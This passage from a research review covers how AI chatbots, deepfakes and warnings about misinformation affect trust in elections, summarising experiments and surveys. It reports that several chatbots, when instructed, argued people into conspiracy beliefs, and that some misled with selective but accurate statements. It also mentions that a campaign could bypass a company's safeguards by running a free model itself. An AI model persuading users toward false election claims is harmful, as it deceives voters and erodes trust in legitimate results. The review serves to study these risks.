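### Corrections, accuracy and refusals

The researchers could easily undo the harm when they tried straight away. They told participants that the AI might have lied, and a second AI with the full transcript rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. The participant who had become 99% sure about the aircraft ended at 10%.

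Hardly anyone gets a correction this good outside an experiment. A voter who hears a false story from a chatbot may not see a rebuttal for weeks, if ever, and whoever writes the rebuttal won't know exactly what the chatbot said. The result does show that people did not cling to beliefs they had just acquired.

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. This cut its power to promote conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds but barely changed its power to refute them. In about 15% of the conversations where it was told to promote a theory, the model made no real case for it and often argued against it while setting out the facts. When it did argue for the theory, it was only 64% as effective as before.

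Accurate statements can still mislead. A chatbot could truthfully report that a county had 3,000 dead people on its voter roll without adding that nobody had voted in their names. A fact-checker who checked each line might find nothing to correct. Costello and colleagues think misleading but accurate statements explain why the accurate version still raised belief by almost 5 points.

GPT-5.2, one of the four newer models in the last experiment, mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories, although the researchers had not told it to be accurate. It tried to promote the theory in 21% of conversations, argued against it in 63% and declined in 16%. Belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to mislead. So a company can build a capable model that resists this use, but the other three models, Claude, Gemini and Grok, complied at least 88% of the time.

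In the last experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they were to share it. Among participants who heard the case against the theory, the share who would post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. Arguing for the theory had much less effect. For the three models that usually complied, the share who would post in favour rose by between 4 and 9 points, and none of these increases was statistically significant.

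People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe. If so, someone persuaded by a chatbot that a vote was rigged may not spread the claim much further. But these posts were imaginary, and a person who stops believing the count has lost trust whether or not they post about it.

### Why factual arguments work

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) studied why AI is good at reducing conspiracy beliefs. Their two experiments involved 2,193 Americans who already believed a conspiracy theory, with an average confidence of about 81 out of 100. In the first experiment, a normal conversation with an AI that argued against the theory lowered belief by 10.9 points.

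The researchers then changed one feature at a time. They halved the length of the AI's replies, presented the conversation as a debate, or told participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds. None of these changes clearly weakened the effect, though the experiment could reliably detect only large differences. But when they told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points.

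In the second experiment, a single AI-written message that responded to the person's own reasons had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation (uncertainty range 58% to 101%). This makes AI more useful for defending elections, because an election office could answer a worried voter's email without having to persuade the voter to spend ten minutes with a chatbot. The experiment tested only arguments against conspiracy theories, but a single message in favour of one might work too.

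Cheap AI gives both sides more material that looks like relevant evidence, so the honest side has an advantage only when something forces the other side to be accurate.

### AI-written warnings before an election

Prebunking means warning people about a false claim and refuting it before they meet it. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 5,432 registered American voters in the two weeks before the 2024 election. Some received GPT-4o-written material refuting rumours about either non-citizens voting or dead and impossibly old people on voter rolls. A comparison group received AI-written material on another subject, such as making a plan to vote. In each group, about nine in ten people got the material from a chatbot and the rest from an article.

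Everyone then read two real articles that spread the rumours, and answered questions on scales from 0 to 10. The researchers questioned 4,385 of these people again the week after the election.

| Difference between the prebunking and comparison groups | Straight after | After the election |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the rumours the material refuted | −0.32 points | −0.20 points |
| Belief in rumours on the other topic | −0.48 | −0.44 |
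| Confidence in the national vote | +0.16 | +0.08 |

The reductions in belief were small but lasting, and they extended to rumours the material had not mentioned. The gain in confidence was smaller, and by the second survey it was no longer distinguishable from zero. The 95% confidence interval then ran from a fall of about 0.06 points to a rise of about 0.21, so the gain may have vanished or lasted in full.

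Trump's victory complicated the second measurement. Between the two surveys, Republicans' confidence rose by roughly one point relative to other voters', about six times the initial effect of the AI material. This is the winner-loser gap again, and it would hide the effect of almost any message about election security.

Before the election, the estimated gain was largest among Republicans, at about 0.25 points. That is encouraging because they started with the least confidence, and fact-checks had failed to restore confidence in the earlier experiment with politicians' tweets. The material did not significantly change people's confidence that their own ballot, or ballots in their county, would be counted correctly. People already tend to trust local voting, and the rumours were about statewide totals.

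The chatbot and the article reduced belief in the rumours by similar amounts, although too few people read the article for the study to detect a small difference. An article costs less than a chatbot and is easier to check before publication. According to Caltech's *Using AI to Thwart Election Misinformation*, prebunking has been hard to do on a large scale because each piece took so much human work. The team's method can produce an article on a new rumour quickly because it combines a reusable prompt written by experts with verified election information.

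Messages that did not rely on AI had similar effects in the United States and Brazil. In *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility*, Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of message. Some participants read explanations of election security based on material from official agencies, and a warning about false claims. Others read statements by people speaking against their own side's interest, such as Republican judges who had rejected Trump's fraud claims.

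In the American experiment, 32.5% of Republicans in the comparison group accepted that Biden had rightfully won in 2020, compared with 38.5% of those who read the security explanations and 43.8% of those who read the Republican officials' statements. In Brazil, where former president Jair Bolsonaro had made similar claims, each approach raised confidence in the 2022 election among his warmest supporters from 20% to about 28%. In follow-up surveys of the Americans about one and two months later, some of the reduction in fraud beliefs remained among those who had read the security explanations, but the increase in their confidence was no longer detectable.

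A third experiment found that the explanations worked at least as well without the warning about false claims. Carey and colleagues conclude that the explanations worked because they contained new facts, which agrees with *Just the Facts*. They suspect that the warning made some Republicans suspicious, since many consider fact-checkers biased.

These studies give a rough idea of how much confidence in the vote changes when belief in fraud changes. In the 2024 experiment, confidence changed about half as much as belief in the rumours. If that ratio held in reverse, an AI that raised belief in a fraud claim by 12 points out of 100 would lower confidence in the vote by about 6 points. However, the ratio may not be stable. In Carey's third experiment, the share of people who believed false statements about elections fell from 19.5% to about 11%, but the share confident in the 2022 vote stayed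 at about 87%.

### What ordinary chatbots say about election fraud

Most people who ask a chatbot about election fraud will use one that nobody has told to promote conspiracy theories. Researchers at the Brennan Center for Justice, which works on voting and election security, tested the major chatbots by posing as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories and repeatedly questioning the answers. Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, says in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) that every chatbot disputed every theory, even under pressure. This surprised him because chatbots tend to agree with their users. The chatbots often praised the user's patriotism before presenting the facts.

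A larger set of tests gave similar results. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six chatbots leading questions about fraud and other controversies in ten states. In English, the chatbots refuted the false or misleading claim in 91% of 300 answers and affirmed it in only 4. In Spanish, they refuted it in 89%.

The chatbots did less well on vaguer claims. Five of the six failed, in at least one of the two languages, to refute a claim about "ballot harvesting" (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina. The chatbots relied heavily on news coverage and fact-checks, which are plentiful for famous claims and scarce for new or local ones. De la Fuente and colleagues call their results a best case for this reason, and because they asked each question only once, whereas in a longer conversation the chatbot might start to agree with the user.

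Norden is less worried about new rumours, because most repeat old themes such as untrustworthy mail ballots or boxes of votes that appear after the polls close. There is also evidence that AI can help when few facts are available. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested this within days of the attempt to assassinate Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Conversations with an AI lowered belief in conspiracy theories about each event by about 7 points out of 100, compared with conversations about something else. For the Trump shooting, where almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, the AI relied more on urging people to wait for evidence.

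Those conversations did not measurably increase trust in the official account of the Trump shooting, though they did for the Kirk killing. An AI might likewise persuade someone that a rumour about the vote count was unfounded without making them trust the officials who ran it.

Ordinary chatbots also give wrong answers by mistake. Half of the answers in the Brennan Center's tests contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study by Forum AI in which nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error. When De la Fuente's team asked practical questions about voting, 12% of the English answers and 18% of the Spanish answers were outdated or wrong.

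Some of these mistakes could keep people's votes from being counted. Five of the six chatbots told Arizona voters that they had five business days after the election to fix a problem with their ballot signature, but the law allowed five calendar days. In 2026, a voter who believed the chatbot could have turned up on 10 November, two days late. That voter might naturally blame the election office, but none of these studies measured whether such experiences reduce trust.

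### Who talks to which chatbot

Because AI can move beliefs in both directions, its overall effect depends on how many people hear each side. Suppose 1,000 people are unsure whether officials rigged a local election, and a conversation moves belief by 12 points either way, roughly as it did with GPT-4o. If 40 of them ask an ordinary chatbot and 10 talk to one run by a dishonest campaign, average belief in the fraud across all 1,000 falls by 0.36 points. If those numbers are swapped, it rises by 0.36 points.

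About half of adults in the United States use ordinary chatbots, and roughly a quarter do so daily, according to a Pew survey cited in the States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026). A dishonest campaign's chatbot would have a far smaller audience, because finding people willing to talk to it is expensive. So for now, the conversations people choose to have with AI about election fraud probably raise confidence in elections more often than they lower it.

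This advantage is smaller than one would expect from the number of chatbot users. Few Americans say they consult chatbots about elections, and those who do may already trust the vote. The most suspicious people may avoid a chatbot they expect to disagree with them, or discount its answers if politicians they trust have called it biased. A campaign could also bypass a company's safeguards by running a free model itself.

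Whether chatbots refute or promote claims of election fraud depends partly on decisions that a few companies could reverse. Claude, Gemini and Grok models readily refuted conspiracy theories, but the same models promoted them when their instructions changed. Governments have some influence too, because 60% of the sources that chatbots cited for De la Fuente's practical voting questions were government sources. Norden worries about what chatbots will do if agencies they used to rely on start publishing false information about elections.

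The main thing missing from the evidence is a field study that measures confidence in elections. In all these experiments, researchers recruited people for a survey and showed them the arguments. A better test would offer a random half of a large group of voters a chatbot that answers questions about elections, let them use it or ignore it, and ask everyone about their confidence before and after the vote.

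Such a study would need to be even larger than the invented trial that emailed an election-fraud article to voters. A simple comparison would need more than 350,000 people in each group if one voter in ten used the chatbot, users' confidence rose by 0.16 points as in the 2024 experiment, and answers varied as much as in the invented trial. The study could be far smaller if it recruited only people who already used an AI assistant, as in the eight-week study of basic income.

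Researchers could hardly run the opposite trial, in which a chatbot tells voters before a real election that officials are rigging it. Evidence about the effects of such a chatbot will probably have to come from studying cases where someone else has used one.

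## Fabricated video and doubt about genuine evidence

AI-made images and video could damage trust by convincing people that fabricated events happened, or by making them doubt genuine recordings. Experiments show that a fake video can hurt an innocent politician's reputation, but there is much less evidence that fakes lower trust in government. The evidence on doubt is mixed, and doubt sometimes leads people to return to sources they already trust.

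### A fake bridge collapse

In *False failures, real distrust*, Ahmed, Masood and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether a fake can lower trust in government. In June 2023, they showed some participants a social media post with an AI-generated picture of a collapsed bridge. Americans saw a bridge in Detroit, and Singaporeans saw one in the west of Singapore. A comparison group saw no post. Everyone then rated their agreement with the statement "I do not trust the government to do the right thing" from 1 to 5.

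Among the 303 Americans, average distrust was 3.48 for those who saw the picture and 3.19 for those who did not, a difference of 0.24 standard deviations. Among the 310 Singaporeans, the picture made no measurable difference. Ahmed and his co-authors suggest this is because Singaporeans trust their government more, rarely see infrastructure fail, and know their small country well enough to suspect a fake.

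The American result was barely statistically significant, and the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than half a point. A study of this size would also miss a real effect of 0.24 SD about half the time, so the picture may have had the same effect in Singapore and gone undetected. The difference between the two countries could also be due to chance.

The comparison group makes the result harder to interpret, because a genuine photograph of a collapsed bridge, or any bad news about public works, might have lowered trust just as much. The researchers also did not check whether participants believed the picture. Americans who did believe it reacted reasonably, since a government that lets bridges collapse deserves less trust. Their trust might have recovered once they learned that the bridge was still standing, but the researchers asked them only once.

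### Fake scandals and the politicians in them

Much more research has tested fakes of individual politicians. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,085 people in which fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal badly damaged an innocent politician's reputation and changed how people said they would vote. Videos made with ordinary editing tricks did as much harm as those made with AI, while fake stories in text alone did no such damage. A fact-check by journalists greatly reduced the harm and in some cases removed it.

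AI has made fake scandals easier to produce, especially for people who could not edit video before, but it may not have made them more damaging, at least with the tools Dan tested.

Researchers disagree about whether video is more dangerous than text. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) made deepfakes with a professional actor and found them about as credible as the same false information in text or audio. PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* describes an Irish experiment with fake stories about two leading politicians, Simon Harris and Mary Lou McDonald. The amateur deepfakes made people less willing to vote for their targets, but did not consistently do more harm than plain text. Dan's fakes may have had an advantage because they showed serious personal misconduct, which many people would hesitate to believe without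 seeing it.

A fake can also do harm when viewers don't believe it. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports an experiment that Michael Hameleers and three colleagues published in *Communication Research*. In 2021, they recruited more than 3,000 American and Dutch participants and showed some of them a deepfake of a politician acting out of character. The American video showed the Democrat Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the rioters who stormed the Capitol, and the Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, making an extreme anti-immigrant speech.

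Viewers found these videos far less believable than genuine ones, but still thought less of the politicians after watching them. The damage was greatest among the politicians' own supporters, probably because opponents already thought poorly of them. Fact-checks made people even less likely to believe the videos but didn't repair the politicians' reputations, and general advice on spotting false news had almost no effect.

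Some of this drop in ratings could be a sensible response to uncertainty. A supporter who would rate Pelosi 30 points lower if the video were genuine, and who thinks there is a 20% chance that it is, could reasonably take off 6 points (20% of 30). But a fact-check lowered belief in the video without restoring any of the lost points, which suggests that uncertainty isn't the whole explanation. The video may also have left an unpleasant association that the correction didn't remove. *Distorting the truth versus blatant lies*, a 2024 experiment with 1,187 people in the same two countries, also found that less plausible deepfakes hurt their targets more, although fewer people believed them.

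The damage in the *Communication Research* experiment had largely faded by the end of the week. A fake released the night before an election could still matter, because the damage would have no time to fade. The experiment's videos had small visual glitches and used voice actors, so the study can't show how people would react to the more convincing fakes that are now easy to make.

### Harm to a politician and harm to an institution

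A fake scandal can harm a politician and even swing a close election without lowering trust in democracy. In the *Communication Research* experiment, the Pelosi video changed how Americans felt about Pelosi but did not make them more sympathetic to the riot. People seem able to think worse of one politician without changing their other political views much.

Some of the damage could still spread to trust in parliament, as the German panel study suggests, but harm that fades within a week has little time to spread. Fakes of dozens of politicians from every party might do more damage by persuading voters that all politicians are corrupt. None of these experiments tested that, because each participant saw fakes of only one or two politicians.

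A fake video of election workers shredding ballots would attack an institution directly. The bridge experiment is the closest test of such a fake, but its result is too uncertain to predict how the video would affect confidence in elections.

### How common fakes weaken genuine evidence

Fakes can also protect guilty people. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit someone gains by falsely calling genuine evidence fake. This excuse becomes more believable as people come to think fakes are more common.

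Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief based on evidence, shows how this works. Suppose, using invented numbers, that newspapers receive 1,000 allegations of bribery against politicians, and that 200 of them (20%) are true. Somebody has a video of the bribe for 160 of the true allegations. When fakes are difficult to make, only 8 of the 800 false allegations come with a convincing fake video. Of the 168 videos, 160 are genuine, so someone who sees one should be about 95% sure that the politician took the bribe.

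If fakes become easy to make and 160 of the false allegations come with a fake video, there will be 320 videos, half of them genuine. A viewer should then be only 50% sure that any one of them is genuine. This makes the genuine videos much weaker evidence than before, even though the videos themselves haven't changed.

At first, 80% of true allegations and 1% of false ones had a video, so a video was 80 times more likely if the bribe had happened. Afterwards, 80% of true allegations and 20% of false ones had a video, so it was only 4 times more likely. The viewer updates a belief by multiplying its odds by this ratio. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 80 gives 20 to 1, but multiplying them by 4 gives only 1 to 1.

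The result also depends on what the viewer thought of the politician beforehand:

| Viewer | Belief before the video | Belief after it, if fakes are rare | Belief after it, if fakes are common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter | 5% | 81% | 17% |
| Undecided voter | 20% | 95% | 50% |
| Opponent | 60% | 99% | 86% |

The video brings supporters and opponents within 18 points of each other when fakes are rare, but leaves them almost 70 points apart when fakes are common, even though everyone has reasoned correctly from the same evidence. Common fakes could therefore make it harder for rival parties to agree that a politician should resign, or that officials counted an election properly, even if nobody believes any particular fake.

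*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the same reasoning to measure the liar's dividend as the probability a viewer assigns to a genuine recording being fake. For the undecided voter in the example, this probability rises from 5% to 50%. One remedy is for cameras to attach a digital signature that forgers can't copy, which would reduce the dividend on signed recordings to zero.

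But signatures would make unsigned recordings less believable. If 90% of the genuine bribery videos were signed, only 16 genuine videos would be unsigned, alongside 160 fakes. An unsigned video would then have only a 9% chance of being genuine, so viewers would have reason to doubt a witness who filmed real wrongdoing on an old phone that couldn't sign videos.

In this example, the politician benefits without denying anything, because the doubt comes from the number of fakes. A denial should add to that doubt only if innocent politicians are more likely to make one than guilty politicians are. If both always claim the video is fake, viewers learn nothing from the claim. Experiments that compare a denial with silence measure only any doubt the denial adds, not the doubt viewers already had.

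### Whether it pays to call a real video fake

For *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans in 2021 and 2022. Participants read about or watched a real incident in which one of four former politicians said something offensive or embarrassing. Some then read an invented response in which the politician called the story false or the video a deepfake. In one version the politician stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and in another the politician blamed political opponents.

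In the two experiments that tested both text and video, calling a written story false raised support for the politician by 0.15 to 0.24 SD compared with saying nothing. In the first of these, 44% of people who read only the story said they would not support the politician, compared with 32–34% of those who also read a denial. Denials even won over some people from the opposing party.

Calling a video a deepfake had no measurable effect in three out of four tests. In the fourth, in November 2022, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. By then, only 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22% in February 2021, so the excuse may have become more believable. But the midterm elections had also just taken place, so party loyalties may have been stronger than usual.

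It is unclear whether politicians' denials of written stories worked because they called the stories fake. In a separate experiment, politicians who blamed misinformation got 0.10 SD more support than those who apologised, but not significantly more than those who simply denied the story. Some of the liar's dividend may be the same benefit that politicians got from denying true stories long before AI existed.

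A smaller experiment found that falsely calling a genuine video a deepfake can work as an excuse. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel tested this in early 2024 on 182 people recruited in Germany, most of them students. Participants watched a genuine video of an American state politician slurring words in a speech, along with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read an invented statement that either called the video a deepfake or apologised.

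Participants rated the politician's leadership ability at about 4.2 out of 7 after the deepfake claim and 3.0 after the apology. Those who read the deepfake claim were also more likely to think the video was fake. This doesn't directly contradict the American results, because Schiff and colleagues compared the deepfake claim with silence. The German study had no group that read neither statement, so it can't show how much of the gap came from the lie raising ratings and how much from the apology lowering them. The apology may well have lowered them, because in it the politician admitted to being drunk at work.

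Doubt about the video seems to explain only a small part of the gap. In the researchers' analysis, about 0.2 of the 1.2 points was associated with a stronger belief that the video was fake. The rest may have come from the apology, or from a confident denial making the politician seem decisive.

The apology group showed signs of doubt even without a denial. For one of the two politicians, people who had read an apology rated the genuine video 4.1 on average, on a scale where 4 meant undecided and 7 meant technically manipulated. Many were apparently unsure about the video even though the politician had just admitted it was real. However, they had read a definition of deepfakes just before rating it, which may have made them more suspicious than they would have been at home.

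Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, showed participants a genuine political video about the European Union's climate policy. Some also saw a bogus fact-check that called the video inaccurate or a deepfake. They found the video less credible than participants who saw no accusation, and the effect lasted three days. The accusations did not change participants' views on the policy, and people found the deepfake accusation less convincing than the milder claim of inaccuracy.

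People can come to doubt a real video when it is called fake, at least if the claim seems to come from an independent fact-checker. It is less certain that an accused politician can create the same doubt. The best evidence that they usually can't is from 2021 and 2022, before most people could make a convincing fake, so it may no longer hold.

### What false denials do to trust

False denials did not lower trust in the media compared with silence in the American experiments, nor did they lower it in the German one. Trust was 0.12 SD lower after a claim of misinformation than after an apology, but perhaps because an apology confirms that journalists got the story right. Only 23–33% of the Americans who read a story without a denial trusted the media, so trust had little room to fall. The effect of a single denial is also weak evidence of what years of denials might do.

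None of these experiments measured trust in parliament, courts or elections. A successful denial could even keep trust higher than it should be, because voters go on supporting a politician who deserves to lose their support. Voters then can't hold that politician to account. Trust might fall later if people notice that guilty politicians keep escaping punishment, but detecting that would take a long study.

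Denials can also be dangerous in a country where trust is already fragile. In Gabon, according to Schiff and colleagues, a claim that a video showing the president in good health was a deepfake helped prompt a failed military coup. The claim cast doubt on evidence that might have calmed people, though it did not create the army's grievances or the rumours about the president's health.

Politicians can also blame AI without denying any particular recording. After riots in France in October 2026, President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign leaders of spreading AI-generated images and false narratives about the unrest. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that he did not say which images he meant. He may have been right that fakes were circulating, but a vague accusation gives people a reason to dismiss genuine footage too.

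### Warnings that make people doubt everything

Doubt can spread even when no politician encourages it. *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?* examined tweets about Russia's invasion of Ukraine and found people calling genuine videos and images deepfakes. Some used the word as an insult for any information they disliked. The study can't show how common this was, or whether these people would have believed the footage if deepfakes had never existed.

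Warnings about AI can have a similar effect. In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) studied 897 Canadians and showed some of them short videos explaining how people can use AI tools to make political disinformation or art. Viewers became more likely to call online news false, but no better at telling true news from false.

In an invented example, someone judges ten true stories and ten false ones, and says that four of the true ones and six of the false ones are false. After a warning, the person rejects one more of each, and so still judges 12 of the 20 correctly. Since most everyday news is true, a warning like this would make people reject far more true stories than false ones.

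This is a problem for anyone who wants to protect elections by warning voters about deepfakes. A general warning could also make voters doubt genuine footage, such as an election office's video of an orderly count. Specific information, such as how observers from both parties check the count, seems safer. That would fit the earlier finding that explanations of election security worked at least as well without a warning about false claims.

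### When doubt sends readers to a trusted newspaper

Greater doubt doesn't always drive people away from reliable news. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German newspaper. In February and March 2025, about 17,000 readers took one of two randomly assigned picture quizzes. In one, they had to identify which pictures were AI-generated, and in the other, where the pictures were taken.

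On the AI quiz, readers could answer left, right, both or neither, so guessing would get 25% right. They averaged 28%, compared with 88% on the other quiz.

Concern about misinformation rose by 0.3 standard deviations among readers who took the AI quiz. Their trust in news fell by 0.1 standard deviations on an index that combined six outlets and platforms, including *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself. But they visited the newspaper's website 2.5% more often over the next three days. After five months, about 3% of them had cancelled their subscriptions, compared with about 4% of those who took the other quiz.

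The researchers' explanation is that AI makes all news harder to trust but most damages trust in the least reliable sources. If trust in a newspaper falls from 9 to 8 out of 10 and trust in social media falls from 5 to 2, readers trust the newspaper less but have more reason to choose it over social media.

The survey answers support this only weakly. In a July 2026 update, Campante and colleagues report that trust in *Süddeutsche Zeitung* fell by 0.02 points on a scale from 0 to 3, while trust in Instagram fell by 0.05, so the newspaper's lead grew by only 0.03 points. Perhaps the quiz reminded subscribers why they were paying for professional journalism, without changing how they ranked their sources.

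The extra visits faded within weeks, although the gain in subscriptions lasted longer. When the researchers surveyed a different group of 1,683 people in February 2026, the AI quiz had no measurable effect on concern or trust, possibly because readers by then already knew how good AI pictures were.

### People without a source they trust

The German result may not apply to people who already distrust the news. About 94% of those who took the quizzes were subscribers, and on average they rated their trust in the newspaper at 2.9 out of 3, so they had a source to turn to when they felt unsure. The increase in visits also came from heavy readers, who were already visiting more than 11 times a day. Among light readers, the quiz made no difference to visits and no clear difference to subscriptions.

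Someone who trusts no newspaper might respond to the same doubts by turning to a partisan influencer or a favourite politician. *It's All Fake News* (Rasul, 2025) describes earlier research which found that people turn to alternative channels as they become more sceptical of the news media. If those channels tell them that every inconvenient video is fake, greater awareness of AI could make them easier to mislead.

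The effect of doubt on trust in democracy probably depends on which sources people turn to when they are unsure. A voter who sees a suspicious video of a ballot box may end up more confident in the count after checking with the election office, or less confident after checking with a politician who says the vote was rigged. None of the experiments covered here tracked both which source people checked after seeing a suspicious video and how they then viewed the election.

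A larger trial with about 150,000 *Süddeutsche Zeitung* subscribers should provide some evidence on what readers do next. Its public registration, *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), describes a plan to send a random third of them an article and quiz on spotting deepfake videos, and then track what they read. But everyone in the trial already subscribes to the newspaper, so it can't show what people without a trusted source would do.

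## Belief that other voters are being manipulated

AI could lower trust in elections without changing anyone's vote. Voters on the losing side usually accept the result because they think the other side's voters, however mistaken, made up their own minds. If they come to believe that AI manipulated those voters, they no longer see the result as the public's decision and have less reason to accept it.

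In a hypothetical election, 520 people vote for one candidate and 480 for the other. A group runs a chatbot campaign for the winner that changes no votes. The losing side hears about the campaign and guesses that it persuaded one in twenty of the winner's voters, or 26 people. If those 26 had voted the other way, the loser would have won 506 to 494. A fairly modest overestimate of chatbots' influence is therefore enough to convince the loser's 480 voters that the wrong candidate took office.

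Election officials can't easily correct this belief, because a recount can show whether ballots were miscounted but not why people voted as they did.

Presumed influence is the effect people believe a message has on others, whether or not it has that effect. People tend to think that harmful media content affects others more than themselves, which researchers call the third-person effect. *The presumed influence of election misinformation on others reduces our own satisfaction* (Nisbet, Mortenson and Li, 2021) applied these ideas to misinformation, meaning false content whether or not anyone spreads it on purpose. Nisbet, Mortenson and Li argue that people put up with decisions they dislike when they think the procedure was fair. A voter who thinks false content misled everyone else will doubt that the procedure was fair, even if it misled nobody.

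Voters who believe AI is manipulating other voters would probably be overestimating its influence, at least for now, since eight weeks of covert persuasion did little to change people's views on basic income. But they would lose trust in democracy even if they were mistaken.

### What surveys show about presumed influence

Nisbet's team surveyed 2,474 Americans in March 2020 and asked how much they thought false or misleading news influenced them and other voters. The more people thought it influenced others, the less satisfied they were with American democracy, whichever party they supported. Satisfaction was 0.22 standard deviations lower for each standard deviation increase in presumed influence on others, after controlling for presumed influence on themselves.

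News coverage may strengthen the belief that other voters are being manipulated. Among Democrats and independents, but not Republicans, those who followed politics more closely thought misinformation had more influence on other voters. American television news ran 6,071 stories mentioning misinformation in 2019, up from 1,875 in 2015. People who followed the news more were still more satisfied with democracy overall, so whatever else linked news and satisfaction outweighed any harm from this coverage.

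Australians show a similar pattern. The AIMN's *Misinformation perception shapes support of democracy* (2026) reports an Adelaide University study in which people who thought they saw misinformation more often tended to view Australian democracy less positively.

Surveys like these can't show which came first. A 2026 study by Chloe Mortenson, Erik Nisbet and Kelly Garrett, summarised in Northwestern University's *New Research Shows Perceptions of Online Misinformation May Undermine Satisfaction with Democracy*, got somewhat closer by following the same people over time. For about 670 Americans who completed all eight surveys between September 2020 and January 2021, the researchers compared each person's answers with that person's own average. People tended to be less satisfied with democracy than usual when they thought misinformation was more widespread, or more persuasive to others, than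 they usually thought. The link with persuasiveness was strongest among liberals, and conservatives showed no clear link.

Events during the study could still have changed both answers. Trump spent the last two months of it trying to overturn his election defeat, which could have made Americans unhappy with their democracy and convinced them that false claims were everywhere. More than half of the participants dropped out before the end.

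### Do warnings about misinformation lower satisfaction?

Mortenson's team then ran an experiment with 2,177 Americans in October 2022, shortly before the midterms. Some saw one of four graphics that described online election misinformation as either widespread or rare, and as either influential or not. A comparison group saw no graphic.

| What the graphic said about misinformation | Satisfaction with democracy, compared with seeing nothing |
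|---|---|
| Widespread and influential | −0.14 SD |
| Widespread but not influential | −0.14 SD |
| Rare but influential | −0.08 SD (could be chance) |
| Rare and not influential | −0.21 SD |

Satisfaction fell even among people who were told that misinformation is rare and fools hardly anyone. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that people lose satisfaction because they think misinformation is fooling other voters. Mortenson and her co-authors had predicted that the message would help. The differences among the four graphics were small enough to be due to chance, so seeing a graphic seems to have mattered more than its content.

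Jungherr and Rauchfleisch got a different result in *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse* (2024). In May 2022, they randomly assigned 1,790 Americans to read an alarmist article about disinformation, a balanced article or no article. Both articles described the same worrying research, but the balanced one added evidence that false content reaches few people and has limited effects.

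| Change on a seven-point scale | Alarmist article | Balanced article |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing made-up news as a problem for the country | +0.17 | −0.81 |
| Satisfaction with democracy | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| Accepting election results even if the winners used false claims | −0.10 (could be chance) | +0.08 (could be chance) |

Satisfaction fell by about 0.11 SD after the alarmist article, close to what Mortenson's team found, but the change was barely statistically significant. Neither article measurably changed answers to the question about accepting results, which came close to testing the argument about losers directly. Support for democracy as a system did not measurably change either.

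The balanced article's results are a problem for the theory here too. The alarmist article increased people's sense of threat by 0.17 points and lowered their satisfaction by 0.19. If the greater sense of threat caused the fall in satisfaction, and reducing it had a proportional opposite effect, the balanced article's 0.81-point drop in perceived threat should have raised satisfaction by about 0.9 points. Satisfaction didn't change, and the confidence interval rules out a rise of more than about 0.2. Perhaps the alarmist article lowered satisfaction because it was gloomy, or the small fall was due to chance. Or fear may lower satisfaction faster than relief restores it.

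### What could explain the different results

The two experiments found fairly similar effects for alarming messages but different effects for reassuring ones. One likely reason is that people believed Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's balanced article, which made them much less worried. In the other experiment, participants rated the reassuring graphic as less credible than the other three, and it did not make them think misinformation was less persuasive. People who have heard for years that lies are ruining elections may be irritated by a graphic that contradicts this, or suspect that someone is hiding something.

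Mortenson and her co-authors also suggest that reassurance could be depressing, because if misinformation isn't to blame for the state of American politics, something more deeply rooted must be. Another of their suggestions is that any mention of misinformation now makes people feel bad about democracy. That can't be the whole explanation, because the balanced article discussed misinformation at length and did no measurable harm.

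The design of the graphics experiment may also have contributed to the results. The researchers removed people who failed to understand the graphic they saw, but the comparison group had no graphic and so faced no such test. The people left in the four graphic groups may therefore have been more careful readers than the comparison group. If careful readers were also less satisfied with democracy, all four graphics would seem to lower satisfaction even if none did. The researchers adjusted for age, sex, education and race, which would remove only some of this difference.

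A third experiment, reported in *Too Much Alarmism* by Eberl, Heřmanová and colleagues, tested alarmist, balanced and reassuring messages on about 2,300 people in Austria and the same number in the Czech Republic. The alarmist message made people see a greater threat to democracy, and the reassuring one made them see a smaller threat. In the preliminary results, however, none of the messages significantly changed satisfaction with democracy. The United States may be unusual, since its politicians so often accuse one another of spreading disinformation.

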